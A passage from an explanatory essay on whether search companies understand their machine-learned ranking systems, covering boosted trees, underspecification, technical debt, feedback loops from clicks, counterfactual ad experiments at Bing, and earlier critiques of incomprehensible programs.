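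The contest also showed that average scores can hide differences between rankers. The gap between the winner and the runner-up was small enough that chance could explain it. Yet choosing the best of the top ten entries for each query would have raised ERR to 0.497, so rankers with almost the same average evidently performed quite differently on individual queries.

### Each tree is readable, the sum is not

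Yahoo's baseline, which has 2,400 trees of 20 nodes each, is a suitable model for the four tests of understanding. To explain why one page ranks above another, an engineer can run both pages through every tree and list the difference in their scores from each one. These differences add up exactly to the difference in the pages' total scores. But the same feature may appear in hundreds of trees, with different thresholds and combined with different features, and a person can't use 2,400 small differences as an explanation.

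The engineer would do worse at predicting the effects of changes. The model has no link weight to cut from 0.4 to 0.2. Each tree fits the error left by the previous trees, so a new feature that alters an early tree alters all the later ones. Microsoft's contest team could not work out good training settings by reasoning either, so they tried many combinations on a cluster of 122 machines. LambdaMART's ERR varied by up to 0.02 depending on the settings, three times the winning margin over the baseline.

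Engineers can repair a learned ranker, usually by adding training examples or features. Yandex's *Search Quality* also claims that they could adjust MatrixNet for one class of queries, such as music, without harming the others. That is plausible if a feature identifies music queries, since the trees can then treat them separately, but the page gives no measurements. Burges points out that LambdaMART may choose a split that worsens results for some queries if the total improves. Hyung-Jin Kim of Google later criticised Microsoft's approach because such systems are hard to fix.

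Boosted trees have an advantage on unfamiliar inputs over the small neural network in the puncture example. The network's penalty for the official notice grew with every link, whereas a tree treats all values beyond its last threshold alike. With the one-tree correction above, the notice scores 0.52, the same as the content farm, and would still score 0.52 with two million links. Boosted trees can still rank an unusual page wrongly, but their scores don't keep getting more extreme as the page's feature values do. Segalovich warned that learned ranking was poorly suited to searches about current events, because new pages have few feature values to learn from.

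### Control by measurement

Nobody could check the function by reading it, so the teams checked its output. According to Dubut, Bing kept some of the judges' ratings out of training and tested the model on them. A model that had memorised its training queries would do well on those queries but badly on the held-out ratings. Bing then watched live users, but their behaviour could be ambiguous. Someone who left after five seconds without clicking may have found nothing useful or may have read the answer on the results page.

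Engineers also tracked which features mattered. Dubut said that much of his colleagues' work was building more predictive features and retiring those with almost no effect, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Has Hundreds Or Thousands Of Features In Their Search Ranking Models* (2019). Yahoo also kept only its most predictive features. Measures of importance help a team decide which features to maintain, but they average a feature's effect across queries and can't explain a particular result.

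People also kept their influence over the goal. Bing's staff chose the features and wrote the guidelines for judges. In *How Bing Ranks Search Results*, Barnard infers from an interview with Dubut that whoever writes those guidelines strongly, though indirectly, affects the weights. An engineer who wants fresher news results can tell the judges to value freshness more, but can't know in advance how much the ranking will change.

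The companies said little about interpretability, though some of their comments were frank. Segalovich listed "opacity of results" among Yandex's challenges and called it "the back side of Machine Learning". According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing* (2019), Dubut said that few people even within Bing truly understood its core ranking. In Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Does Not Know Its Ranking Signal Weights* (2020), Fabrice Canel of Microsoft says that nobody at the company really knew the weight of an individual signal, because machine learning set all the weights.

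Canel's admission is less alarming than it sounds. In a sum of trees, a signal has no single weight to know, because its effect depends on the other signals. Bing's engineers could still measure the effect of removing it. They could no longer state a general rule about links or freshness and be sure that the ranking followed it, but they accepted this because held-out ratings and live tests showed better results.

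### Final ranking in 2025 and 2026

The most advanced parts of large search engines are now neural networks rather than boosted trees over hand-built features. Yandex reports that it began using neural networks to compare queries with page titles in 2016 and with full texts in 2017, and that in 2020 it introduced YATI, a transformer (the kind of network behind today's language models). Microsoft's *Make Every feature Binary* describes a sparse neural network with 135 billion parameters that the company added to Bing.

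By 2025 and 2026 the large engines were using language models to judge how well a page answers a query, usually combined with older signals and rankers. A Bing ranking manager's profile page at Microsoft lists LightGBM alongside very large deep learning models and sparse networks. Smaller search systems are still moving from hand-tuned rules to learned ranking. *Learning-to-Rank in B2B e-commerce catalogs* (Krasnov, 2026) proposes replacing rule-based ranking with LightGBM in an online catalogue of do-it-yourself goods.

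## The case that knowing the training process is enough

Nobody at Bing knew the weight of an individual signal, but its engineers knew exactly how they had made the ranker, including which judgments the company had collected and what kind of model the algorithm fitted to them. They also knew how well the model predicted ratings not used in training. Perhaps that is all the owner of such a system needs to know. On this view, engineers' understanding has shifted from the learned function (the mapping from features to scores) to the training process that produced it.

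### A hundred lines of code and millions of weights

Lillicrap and Kording (2019) note in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that a programmer can define a network that learns to recognise objects in fewer than 100 lines of code, and that students on deep learning courses come to understand those lines. Training then sets millions of weights. Anyone with access can read each weight and repeat each calculation, but Lillicrap and Kording know nobody who feels they understand how such a network tells a cat from a dog.

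This case depends on the idea that people need a short description of a thing to understand it. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found similar rules for Go, and any short set leaves out much of what would improve a player's game. Recognising objects is more like Go, because most of what a network needs to learn is facts about the world. For example, no general principle implies that balloons are made of rubber or foil, or that clowns often hold them.

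Search depends on such facts too. For example, no general rule about language implies that the Teak Patio is a shop in Palo Alto. A ranker that only combines a few hundred features has to store fewer of these facts than a network that reads the page, so its function may be easier to shorten, although Yahoo's was still long, at 2,400 trees.

Someone with only a network's weights could do little except run it on its original task, while someone who knows the architecture, loss function and learning rule can alter the network or build another one. Lillicrap and Kording value this second kind of knowledge because it allows useful "interventions and predictions", but they do not say it is enough. They were advising neuroscientists to study how brains learn, and they left open the possibility that someone will find a compact way to describe trained networks. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding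 in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls research on networks' inner workings "pre-paradigmatic", although researchers can measure and replicate the entire training process.

### Two algorithms and three kinds of transparency

A ranking system can be opaque for reasons other than its learned weights. Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the Machine "Thinks"* separates three sources of opacity: companies keep their methods secret, most people can't read code, and machine learning works with so many dimensions at once that even experts can't turn the calculation into reasons. A shopkeeper whose page drops in the results may face all three, while the search company's own engineers mostly face the last.

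In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), the philosopher Kathleen Creel also focuses on opacity that troubles experts, and divides transparency into three kinds. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a program carries out, structural transparency is knowing how the code carries it out, and run transparency is knowing what happened when the program ran on a particular machine with particular data. Each can exist without the others. For example, cosmologists knew what two standard software packages should calculate, but discovered coding errors only when they compared the results. Correct code can also give wrong answers, as when cosmic rays flip bits in a balloon-borne telescope.

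Creel notes that a machine learning system contains at least two algorithms, one that guides the learning and one that the system learns. A well-organised search team can have all three kinds of transparency for the learning algorithm. It knows the method, has the code, and keeps a log of each training run, including the data and the random seed (the number that fixes the run's random choices, such as the starting weights).

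The team can have run transparency for the learned function, because it can record every feature value and intermediate number behind one result. That record is enough to catch some faults, such as a page that fell in the results because the crawler recorded its 2,000 links as zero. But the team has no general account of how the function turns features into scores, and in Creel's view knowing how the learning algorithm works doesn't give them one.

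### Prediction before explanation

Leo Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, gave an early reason to do without such an account. He described two cultures in statistics. The first, which by his estimate included 98% of statisticians, assumes a form for the process that generates the data, such as a weighted sum plus random noise, then estimates and interprets the weights. The second treats that process as unknown and looks for any function that predicts well on held-out data. Breiman, who had worked as a consultant for 13 years, belonged to the second. He gave single decision trees an A+ for interpretability and forests of trees an F, but on one letter-recognition task a single tree misclassified 12.4% of the test cases and a forest only 3.4%.

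Leo Breiman's main complaint about readable models also applies to hand-tuned ranking. Conclusions drawn from a fitted formula, he wrote, "are about the model's mechanism, and not about nature's mechanism". An analyst can pick five variables out of 30 in about 140,000 ways, and many of the resulting formulas usually fit almost equally well but weight different variables. So an engineer can learn from a weight of 0.4 on links what the formula does, but not how much links matter to users.

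Breiman advised analysts to seek accuracy first and "then try to understand why". Judea Pearl (2020), in *Causally Colored Reflections on Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling"*, was still unhappy with the emphasis on prediction, and distinguished models that describe data from models of the process that generates the data. That distinction matters whenever a search company changes its ranking, because clicks under the old ranking may be a poor guide to clicks under the new one.

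The philosopher Emily Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that an opaque model can still help people understand the world. What limits them is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it models. She compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque:

- One identifies skin cancer from photographs. Doctors already have good evidence that the look of a mole is related to cancer, so the network can add to what they understand.
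- Another predicts diseases from medical records, after training on more than 700,000 patients. It did badly on uncomplicated diabetes, probably because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test says little about a patient. The network was partly tracking doctors' decisions.
- The last guesses sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. Its developers took its accuracy as support for a theory about prenatal hormones, but many of the features it used were cultural, such as grooming.

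Her argument supports the case for the training process more than it may seem to. In ranking, the uncertain link is between the labels and what users need, and engineers learn about it by studying the data. An engineer who knows that people tend to click the first result already understands something important about a ranker trained on clicks, without inspecting its weights.

Sullivan asks whether a model helps people understand disease or segregation, and she grants that opacity can make the model itself harder to understand. Engineers need that understanding to repair a fault. Sullivan also wants some indirect check on which inputs the network relies on, and the training process alone doesn't provide one.

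Philosophers still dispute her comparison of neural networks to toy models, which are simplified models that show how something could happen. In *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, Jensen (2025) treats neural networks as phenomenological models, which capture regularities without describing their causes. That description seems to fit ranking better, since a ranking model predicts which page raters will prefer but contains no theory of why.

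### A good page near the bottom

Put together, these ideas give an argument that a search team could use to defend a ranker it can't read:

1. The training process determines the learned function. Anyone who repeats it with the same data, settings and random seed will get essentially the same model.
2. The team knows the whole process, because it chose or recorded every part.
3. Tests on held-out data show how the function behaves on the queries that users send.
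4. A team that knows how a system came about and how it behaves knows enough to run and improve it.

Therefore the team understands the system in the way that matters.

The official notice in the puncture example had 2,000 links but only a modest text match, and the learned model scored it far below a content farm. Suppose the model had millions of parameters instead of eight, so that nobody could read it, and the cycling body complained. The team would have a complete record of how it trained the model.

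The team can say that the algorithm adjusted the weights to agree with the raters, but that is true of every page on the list, so it doesn't explain this one's position. The team can learn more by searching the data for pages with many links and a modest text match. If it finds 300 content farms and no official notices, it has a good hypothesis about why the notice fell. To confirm it, someone has to experiment on the function itself, for instance by lowering the notice's link count and scoring it again.

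The team can also predict part of what a change will do. Adding 500 official notices that raters have marked as good should raise similar pages, but the team can't say by how much or which other pages will move. Researchers who control every part of training still get surprises. In grokking, for example, a network that seems for a long time only to memorise its training examples abruptly starts to do well on new ones. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, a researcher discovered this after forgetting to stop a training run before a holiday.

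Knowing the training process helps most when engineers need to repair a model. The team retrains it with the new examples, checks that the notice ranks higher and that NDCG on held-out queries hasn't fallen, and releases it. The team never needs to read the learned function, though a content farm with 2,000 links might also have risen in the rankings.

The team learned of the fault from a complaint, without having predicted it. A careful engineer could have listed the kinds of page missing from the training data and marked them as risky. That list would have been a useful warning, but the engineer couldn't have told from it whether the model would score such pages too high or too low.

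The team also probably doesn't know its data as well as the second step of the argument assumes. Lillicrap and Kording point out that someone could hear every image and label in a training set read aloud and still not understand the whole. A team that trains on 13 terabytes, as Bing did, can look up any record and still not know what is missing until it thinks to search for it.

### One process, many functions

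The most serious trouble is with the claim that held-out tests show how the function behaves. Here is a second network of the same shape as the one in the puncture example, where x is again the number of links divided by 100:

u = max(0, 2.0 × match + 0.1x − 0.6)

v = max(0, 0.5x − 0.2 × match − 1.2)

score = u + 0.5v

| Page | Match | Links | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
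| A, club guide | 0.9 | 30 | 1.30 | 1.23 |
| B, magazine article | 0.6 | 70 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| C, content farm | 0.4 | 200 | −0.30 | 0.40 |
| Official notice | 0.4 | 2,000 | −4.4 | 6.6 |

Both networks put the three rated pages in the right order, so both have a perfect NDCG of 1, but one places the notice last and the other places it first. If the held-out queries contain only pages like A, B and C, the team can't tell which network it has.

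In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training process underspecified when it can return many functions that score about equally well on held-out data. The danger is that these functions may behave differently elsewhere. Breiman had noticed something similar when he trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting weights and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error.

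D'Amour and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, looked for the problem in realistic systems by training the same model many times, usually changing only the random seed. They checked that the copies did almost equally well on ordinary held-out data, then gave each copy stress tests, sets of inputs that each probe one behaviour. If every copy had got worse by the same amount, the likely cause would have been a mismatch between the training data and the new inputs. Differences between the copies meant that the training process had not determined the behaviour.

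In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary test did little to predict its score on the pixelated one.

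Another experiment used BERT, a language model from 2018. The team trained it five times from scratch, then adapted each version 20 times to score how similar two sentences are, which gave 100 models. All of their scores agreed closely with people's, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. For the stress test, the team compared sentences such as "a doctor is walking" with "a man is walking" and "a woman is walking". The gap between the two similarity scores had a correlation of only 0.3 with the share of women in each occupation in some models, but 0.7 in others. The more accurate models were not reliably less stereotyped, so a company could not have counted on reducing stereotyping by choosing the most accurate one.

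None of these models ranked search results. The closest evidence from ranking comes from the Yahoo contest, where entries with almost the same average score did well on different queries. But those entries came from different teams using different methods. Still, a company that trains a large ranker and accepts it based on average held-out scores is doing what D'Amour and colleagues warn about. Their results also give some support to the Google search team's old fear of errors on unfamiliar queries.

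A defender could reply that the random seed is part of the training process, so a team that records it has determined the function. That repairs the first step of the argument, but the team still can't predict the model's behavior. An engineer who knows the seed can reproduce the model exactly, but still has to test it to find out how it treats an official notice.

Simple, readable models can be underspecified too. D'Amour and colleagues give the example of a standard epidemic model with two parameters, the transmission rate β and the number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, cases grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so early data can determine only that difference. A β of 0.5 with a D of 5 gives growth of 0.3 a day, and so does a β of 0.4 with a D of 10. But about 23% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case, and about 40% in the second. An epidemiologist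 can see from the equation that early data don't determine β and D separately, and can then measure how long people stay infectious. With a large network, engineers usually have to train several copies and compare them to find what the data don't determine.

### Stress tests, rollouts and rollbacks

D'Amour and colleagues respond to the problem with more testing, and much of it would suit a search engine. A team could compare NDCG across languages, or measure it on queries from a week with a major news event. It could also change one thing about a page and see how the score changes. Raising a page's links from 200 to 2,000 while holding its text match at 0.4 would have revealed the problem in both small networks, since one network's score drops by about four points and the other's rises by about six. The team could then add training examples or a monotonic constraint.

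Fixing such a fault need not make the model less accurate. If many functions do equally well on held-out data, the team can pick one that also passes the stress tests. In one of the medical experiments, a model that predicts kidney injury relied partly on the time of day when staff ordered tests. D'Amour and colleagues trained a version without the time information that did just as well on the standard test.

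The work grows with the number of requirements, however, because passing one stress test is often a poor predictor of passing another. If a newly trained ranker has an 80% chance of passing each of five unrelated tests, only about a third of training runs will pass all five (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and the team should expect to train about three rankers to get one it can use. Someone also has to think of each test. The team in the puncture example would have needed to suspect that very large link counts were a problem.

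D'Amour and colleagues advise treating a stress-test result as a fact about one trained model, not about the method that produced it. When a team retrains a learned ranker to fix the problem with the official notice, it gets a new function, and its earlier test results may no longer hold. The team therefore has to rerun the whole set of tests after every repair. By contrast, an engineer who cuts the link weight in a hand-tuned formula knows that the other terms haven't changed.

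A staged rollout, in which the company first releases a model to a small share of users, protects people from faults that nobody thought to test for. With the kind of rare fault that worried Google's search team, a release to 0.1% of traffic cuts the number of bad results a thousandfold, but it also makes the fault harder to notice because the team has less evidence.

If the team notices a fault, it can quickly roll back to the previous model, provided it has kept that model and the features that model needs. Users then lose the new model's improvements and get the old model's faults back, though those are at least familiar. The team doesn't learn from the rollback what went wrong, and it needs at least a guess about the cause to decide what to change before training again.

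## The case that machine learning makes the whole system harder to understand

When a team rolls back a bad ranking model, the cause may lie outside the model. Another team may have changed a signal that the model uses, or the previous ranking may have distorted the clicks the model learned from. Google engineers led by D. Sculley argued that connections like these, more than any single unreadable model, make learned systems hard to run. They first made the case in a workshop paper, *Machine Learning: The High Interest Credit Card of Technical Debt* (Sculley, Davydov and colleagues, 2014), and expanded it in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015).

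Technical debt is a metaphor that the programmer Ward Cunningham introduced in 1992 for the extra work that shortcuts create later. If a shortcut saves ten days but adds half a day to every later change, the team has lost time overall by the twenty-first change. Taking on debt can still be sensible, and engineers can reduce it by simplifying code, deleting unused parts and writing tests. Sculley and colleagues argue that learned systems build up all the ordinary kinds of debt, plus a kind that engineers can't find by reading the code, because it lies in the data passing between components.

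Programmers normally keep a large system manageable by dividing it into modules with specifications, so that an engineer can change one module without studying the others. But companies turn to machine learning when they can't write the specification. Nobody can define a good result for every query, for example, which is why search companies pay raters to judge examples. A learned ranker's behaviour therefore depends on the data it receives, and a change in a distant component can alter its rankings. If this is right, a team could read its ranking model line by line and still fail to predict how a change will affect the product.

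### Changing anything changes everything

Sculley and colleagues sum up entanglement, where changing one signal alters the effect of the others, as "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

Suppose a ranker has two signals, the number of sites that link to a page and the number that mention it without a link. Popular pages tend to have many of both, so the two signals have a correlation of 0.8. Links have a correlation of 0.74 with raters' scores, and mentions 0.70. If engineers rescale all three quantities to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the weights that minimise the squared error satisfy two equations:

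w(links) + 0.8 × w(mentions) = 0.74

0.8 × w(links) + w(mentions) = 0.70

Solving the equations gives weights of 0.5 for links and 0.3 for mentions. Suppose the team then removes links, perhaps because too many sites sell them. The first equation disappears and the second loses its first term, so the weight on mentions becomes 0.70. It has more than doubled, although nobody changed that signal and users want the same pages as before. This greatly benefits anyone who sells mentions, which the team did not intend.

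An engineer could have calculated the new weight by hand, as 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.5, and a computer can do the same for a weighted sum of 200 signals. No such formula exists for boosted trees or a neural network, so the team has to retrain the model to see the effect. Entanglement therefore makes changes hardest to predict when the learned function is also unreadable. Hand-tuned formulas have a milder version of the problem, because an engineer's weight of 0.3 would stay the same after links were removed but would no longer be the best value. "Everything" is also an exaggeration, since removing links would not change the weight on mentions if the two were uncorrelated.

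Whole models can become entangled too. Averaging several models, as Microsoft's winning team did in the Yahoo contest, works well when they make different mistakes. Suppose two models each have an average squared error of 1 and their errors are unrelated. The average of their scores then has a squared error of 0.5. An engineer cuts one model's error to 0.8, but the new version makes many of the same mistakes as the other model, and their errors now have a correlation of 0.6. The error of the average rises to 0.72, and even the best weighting of the two models reduces it only to 0.70.

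*Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) describes self-defeating improvements, in which one model gets better but another that uses its output gets worse, even after the second model is retrained. For example, an image model may get better at telling cats from dogs by treating all dogs alike, which makes it less useful to a second model that identifies breeds. The researchers, most of them at Facebook, also produced the effect in a realistic system that detects cars and pedestrians from stereo images, but this doesn't show that the problem is common in ranking.

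### Corrections, hidden users and borrowed signals

Some entanglement comes from the way teams divide their work. If a search engine's main ranker scores local shops 0.3 too low, the local search team might train a small second model that takes the ranker's score and learns to add 0.3 for shops, rather than retrain the ranker. A mobile team might then train a third model on top of the second, creating a correction cascade. If the main team later fixes the original fault, local shops will score 0.3 too high until the other teams retrain. The fix makes the product worse on the day it launches, so the company may never launch it, a situation Sculley and colleagues call an "improvement deadlock". They advise adding features that let the first model recognise the special cases and learn the correction itself, or else accepting the extra work of building a separate model.

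Teams in a cascade at least know about one another, but an undeclared consumer uses a model's output without the knowledge of the team that runs the model. Engineers who are short of time use the most convenient signal they can find, and a model's scores are often available in a log. Suppose a maps team takes the search ranker's scores from such a log and shows only businesses that score above 0.5. The search team then rescales its scores from 0–1 to 0–100. The search results don't change, but nearly every business now passes the maps team's threshold. The search team couldn't have tested for this because it didn't know the maps team was using its scores, and the maps team will look for the fault in its own code.

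A ranker also depends on signals that other teams produce. Suppose a crawler counts every link twice, so the ranker learns half the correct weight for links. When the crawler's owners fix the count, every page gets half the credit it should for links, and results get worse. Sculley and colleagues call such inputs unstable data dependencies. They note that compilers can list which pieces of code depend on each other, but similar tools for data are much less common.

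Old signals can be just as dangerous. In one of their examples, a company changes its product numbers but keeps the old numbers as a feature to ease the transition. The model still uses them for some products. A year later somebody deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, and the model fails because of a feature it didn't need.

### Rankings that shape their own data

A system that learns from clicks partly learns from its own earlier decisions. Suppose two pages, X and Y, answer the same query, and X starts in first place and Y in second. Of 1,000 people who search, 900 look at the first link and 450 at the second.

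| Page | Position | People who look | Share who click after looking | Clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 900 | 20% | 180 |
| Y | 2 | 450 | 30% | 135 |

People who look at result Y are more likely to click it, but result X gets more clicks because it is listed first. A system trained on raw clicks therefore keeps X on top. The next 1,000 searches produce the same pattern, and more data only increases the system's confidence in the wrong order. If Y had started in first place, it would have received 270 clicks to X's 90 and stayed first.

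Engineers can break the loop if they know how much attention each position gets. They can, for example, measure this by swapping the two links for a small random share of users. X's click rate then falls from 18% in first place to 9% in second, so second place must get half as much attention as first. Doubling Y's 13.5% click rate in second place gives 27%, which is higher than X's 18%, so Y moves up.

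Nayak's "currency conversion" example has the same structure. The notes published by the U.S. Department of Justice contain no formula, and the signals' names are redacted, so the Google engineer's correction for position may have differed from the swap described here. According to the same notes, Google avoids simply predicting clicks, partly because clicks are easy to manipulate.

Google's early signal compared clicks with appearances, so a feedback loop evidently doesn't require a learned model, but a learned model can make the loop harder to find. Google's engineers could see what was wrong by looking at one signal, whereas training on clicks may spread the effect of position across thousands of parameters.

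Two systems can also influence each other through their users. One model may choose the products on a web page while another chooses the reviews beside them. If the reviews get better, people may click on different products, and the first model will learn from those clicks. Sculley and colleagues call this a hidden feedback loop. The teams running the two systems may share no code or data, and if they rarely update their models, the effect may build up too slowly for anyone to notice. Trading models at two rival investment firms could influence each other in the same way.

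### Predicting a change to Bing's ads

*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2013), by Bottou, Peters and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, describes how these problems affected the system that placed ads on Bing. The system scored each ad by multiplying the estimated chance that a user would click it by the advertiser's bid. Ads that scored above a minimum called the reserve could appear in the "mainline", a prominent position on the results page. Others went to a less noticeable sidebar.

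The question was whether the click model should have a new signal. When it estimated clicks on the second mainline ad, should it consider how attractive the first one was? The researchers took 2,000 pages where the model had given the first ad a low chance of a click and 2,000 where it had given a high one. They then counted clicks on the second ad:

| Estimate for first ad | All pages | Low estimate for second ad | High estimate for second ad |
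|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6.2% | 5.1% | 18.1% |
| High | 7.5% | 4.8% | 15.6% |

An attractive first ad seems to help the second over all pages, but to hurt it when the comparison includes only second ads with similar estimates. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. It probably happens here because people who are shopping click more on every ad, so the overall figures partly compare shoppers with everyone else. Splitting the pages removes some of that difference, but another unknown cause could reverse the answer again. The samples are also small enough that chance could explain each gap, so the table illustrates the problem but doesn't establish a fact about ads.

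Even a correct reading of the table wouldn't have told the engineers what to do, and the researchers concluded that making sense of such data was "just too complex". The new signal would probably have made the click estimates more accurate. It would also have lowered the estimates for second ads on shopping searches and pushed some of those ads into the sidebar, which would probably have reduced Bing's clicks and revenue. The engineers could have lowered the reserve to compensate, but they couldn't tell from the logs what the overall result would be.

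They got better answers by adding randomness on purpose. For five weeks, on part of Bing's traffic, the system multiplied the reserve by a random number on each page, usually between 0.52 and 1.74. It recorded 22 million pages. Because the number was random, shoppers were no more likely than anyone else to get a low reserve. The researchers could then estimate the effect of a new policy by giving each page a weight:

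weight = probability of its reserve under the new policy / probability of its reserve in the experiment

In a simpler experiment, half the pages have a low reserve and average 0.30 clicks, and the other half have a high reserve and average 0.20. To estimate what would happen if 80% of pages had the low reserve, engineers give those pages a weight of 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 and the others a weight of 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. The weighted average is 0.28 clicks per page, which the company can calculate without running the new policy.

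Bottou and colleagues checked their method by running a separate share of traffic with reserves about 18% lower. The measured results closely matched the estimates. The randomness itself slightly increased the number of mainline ads but had no significant effect on clicks or revenue.

So Bing's engineers could predict the effect of this change by experiment, without reading the click model. Their estimates became much less certain for reserves outside the range the experiment had covered. They also assumed that users and advertisers wouldn't react, although too many irrelevant ads can teach people to ignore ads altogether. The researchers proposed a further method for estimating the long-term effects of small changes. An ordinary A/B test does include users' reactions, but it typically took a couple of months, and nobody could easily divide advertisers into separate groups because they compete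 in the same auctions. The researchers knew how most parts of the system worked because engineers had designed them, but they had no such knowledge of how people choose what to click.

### What later studies measured

Sculley and colleagues argued from experience at Google and reported no measurements, such as fault counts or repair times. They suggested that a mature system may be at most 5% machine learning code, with the rest moving data in and out of it, but gave no data for the figure. They also acknowledged that technical debt provides no strict metric. Six years later, *Production Machine Learning Pipelines* (2021) still described the evidence for such problems as anecdotal.

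In *An Empirical Study of Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Machine Learning Software*, Bhatia, Khomh and colleagues (2023) tested Sculley's claims. To measure debt, they counted the comments in which programmers admit to a shortcut, such as "300 iterations seems good enough but you can certainly train longer". A text classifier flagged 1.87% of comments in 318 open-source machine learning projects and 0.92% in 318 other projects, all written in Python.

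Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif (2026), in *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software*, repeated the study with 159 projects of each kind and added 159 built around large language models. The gap had shrunk:

| Type of project | Comments flagged as debt | Median time before removal | First debt in a file ever removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 3.95% | 553 days | 4.2% |
| Other machine learning | 4.10% | 401 days | 2.8% |
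| No machine learning | 3.23% | 776 days | 4.2% |

The rate for machine learning projects was now only 1.27 times the rate for ordinary software, compared with about twice in the earlier study. Selvanayagam and colleagues suggest that tools and practices have matured. That may be part of the reason, but the rate for ordinary projects had more than tripled, so the two studies probably sampled rather different software. The classifier also makes many mistakes. The researchers checked 377 flagged comments from language-model projects by hand and found that 44% were not admissions of debt. If 44% of the flagged comments were wrong for machine learning projects and 30% for ordinary ones, the remaining gap would almost disappear.

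Counting the comments in which programmers admit to shortcuts is a poor test of Sculley's argument. Bhatia and colleagues left out debt in data and in trained models, where entanglement and feedback loops arise. Programmers also can't admit to shortcuts they don't know about, and Sculley was mainly concerned with hidden debt.

*How ML Breaks* (Papasian and Underwood, 2020) examined years of outages in one of Google's largest and oldest machine learning pipelines and found that most had little to do with machine learning. In her 2021 talk *Demystifying ML in Production*, Google engineer Mary McGlohon attributed 30% of the outages to machine learning and 40% to the difficulty of running software across many computers. Typical causes included overloaded servers, badly tested releases and unexpected interactions between systems.

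These figures support half of Sculley's case. The trouble did come mostly from the system around the model, but much of it would also have affected a large system with no learned parts. However, the count includes only outages that somebody noticed. The system that kept page X above page Y, for example, would never have caused an outage. Underwood (2021) warned in *ML Outage Fable* that model quality is hard to monitor, so the public often discovers a problem first. The opening chapter of a book that Sculley later co-wrote (O'Reilly, *Chapter 1. Introduction*) lists common failures that could occur in any data pipeline, but adds that models can also fail silently, for instance because of missing data.

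### Remedies and their limits

Sculley and colleagues recommend regularly removing each signal in turn, retraining the model, and deleting the signals that make little difference. Google retires signals, for example when it develops a better one or when changes to the web make an old one less useful. But the removal test can give misleading results when signals are entangled. In the example with links and mentions, the two signals together explain 58% of the variation in raters' scores, while links alone explain 55% and mentions alone 49%. Removing only mentions therefore lowers the total by 3 percentage points, and removing only links lowers it by 9. A team that tests them separately might conclude that it can delete both, and lose all 58 points.

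Access controls help because a team that must approve every use of its scores knows whom to warn before changing them. Engineers can also protect a model from sudden changes in a signal by freezing a copy of the signal and switching to the new version only after testing it. But the frozen copy gradually goes out of date, and the company has to maintain several versions.

Monitoring can catch some of the problems that get past these precautions. Sculley and colleagues suggest comparing the average prediction with what actually happens, separately for different kinds of query or user. A sudden gap would reveal the crawler's corrected link count within hours. The comparison would miss the feedback loop between X and Y, because a model trained on raw clicks would correctly predict, every day, a click rate of 18% for X and 13.5% for Y. Only changing the order for some users can expose that fault,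 and this means knowingly showing a few people a result that the system rates as worse.

All this takes time that a team could spend on new features, so Sculley and colleagues also want companies to reward engineers for deleting features and reducing complexity as much as for improving accuracy. Many companies seem to do much less. *Unsolved Problems in MLOps*, a 2025 article by Murphy and Underwood, cites a survey in which half of the responding practitioners didn't monitor their models' performance in live use. Murphy and Underwood also argue that staged rollouts may leave engineers with no stable baseline for comparison with a new model, because companies often run several models at once and these can influence one another.

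## Were hand-tuned systems ever well understood?

Companies can have lost their understanding of ranking systems only if they had it when engineers wrote the formulas. Singhal claimed in 2008 that Google did. But computer scientists had been warning since the 1960s that people can write every line of a program and still not know what it will do.

Marvin Minsky's *Why Programming Is a Good Medium for Expressing Poorly Understood and Sloppily-Formulated Ideas* (1967) describes a program that tries to get missionaries and cannibals across a river in a small boat. When the missionaries got eaten, the programmer added a rule that rejected certain moves. He could do this without knowing much about how the program already chose its moves, so an older rule might keep the new one from ever running and leave the problem unsolved. He could then either work out how the whole program worked or add another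 rule. After enough patches, Minsky wrote, a programmer "begins to hope instead of know", and when several people add rules, none of them understands the whole program. A search team that adds a special formula for hometown shops runs a similar risk.

In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972), Joseph Weizenbaum worried about the huge programs that governments and armed forces relied on. He contrasted them with Mathlab, a mathematics program based on a specific mathematical theory. Unless Mathlab had a bug, anyone who disputed its answer had to dispute that theory. The huge programs had no such theory behind them. Teams had patched them together over many years, and most of the original programmers had moved on before the programs were used. Weizenbaum concluded that these programs made decisions by rules that nobody knew explicitly, and that any substantial change would probably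 break them. He developed this argument in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*.

A hand-tuned ranking formula has the first of these weaknesses. No theory of relevance implies that links should have a weight of 0.4, so a website owner who disputes a ranking has nothing to check it against. But Weizenbaum was wrong about change, at least for search. Google altered its formula about ten times a week, because raters and live tests could reveal most of the harm a change did before Google released it widely.

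In *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, a master's thesis that Weizenbaum supervised, Rosenberg (1980) argued that whether a system is comprehensible depends on who is using it and for what. An airline reservation system may be clear to the clerks who use it every day and baffling to the analysts who have to modify it. People can also know a system well enough to rely on it but not to risk changing it.

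### Knowledge that leaves with the team

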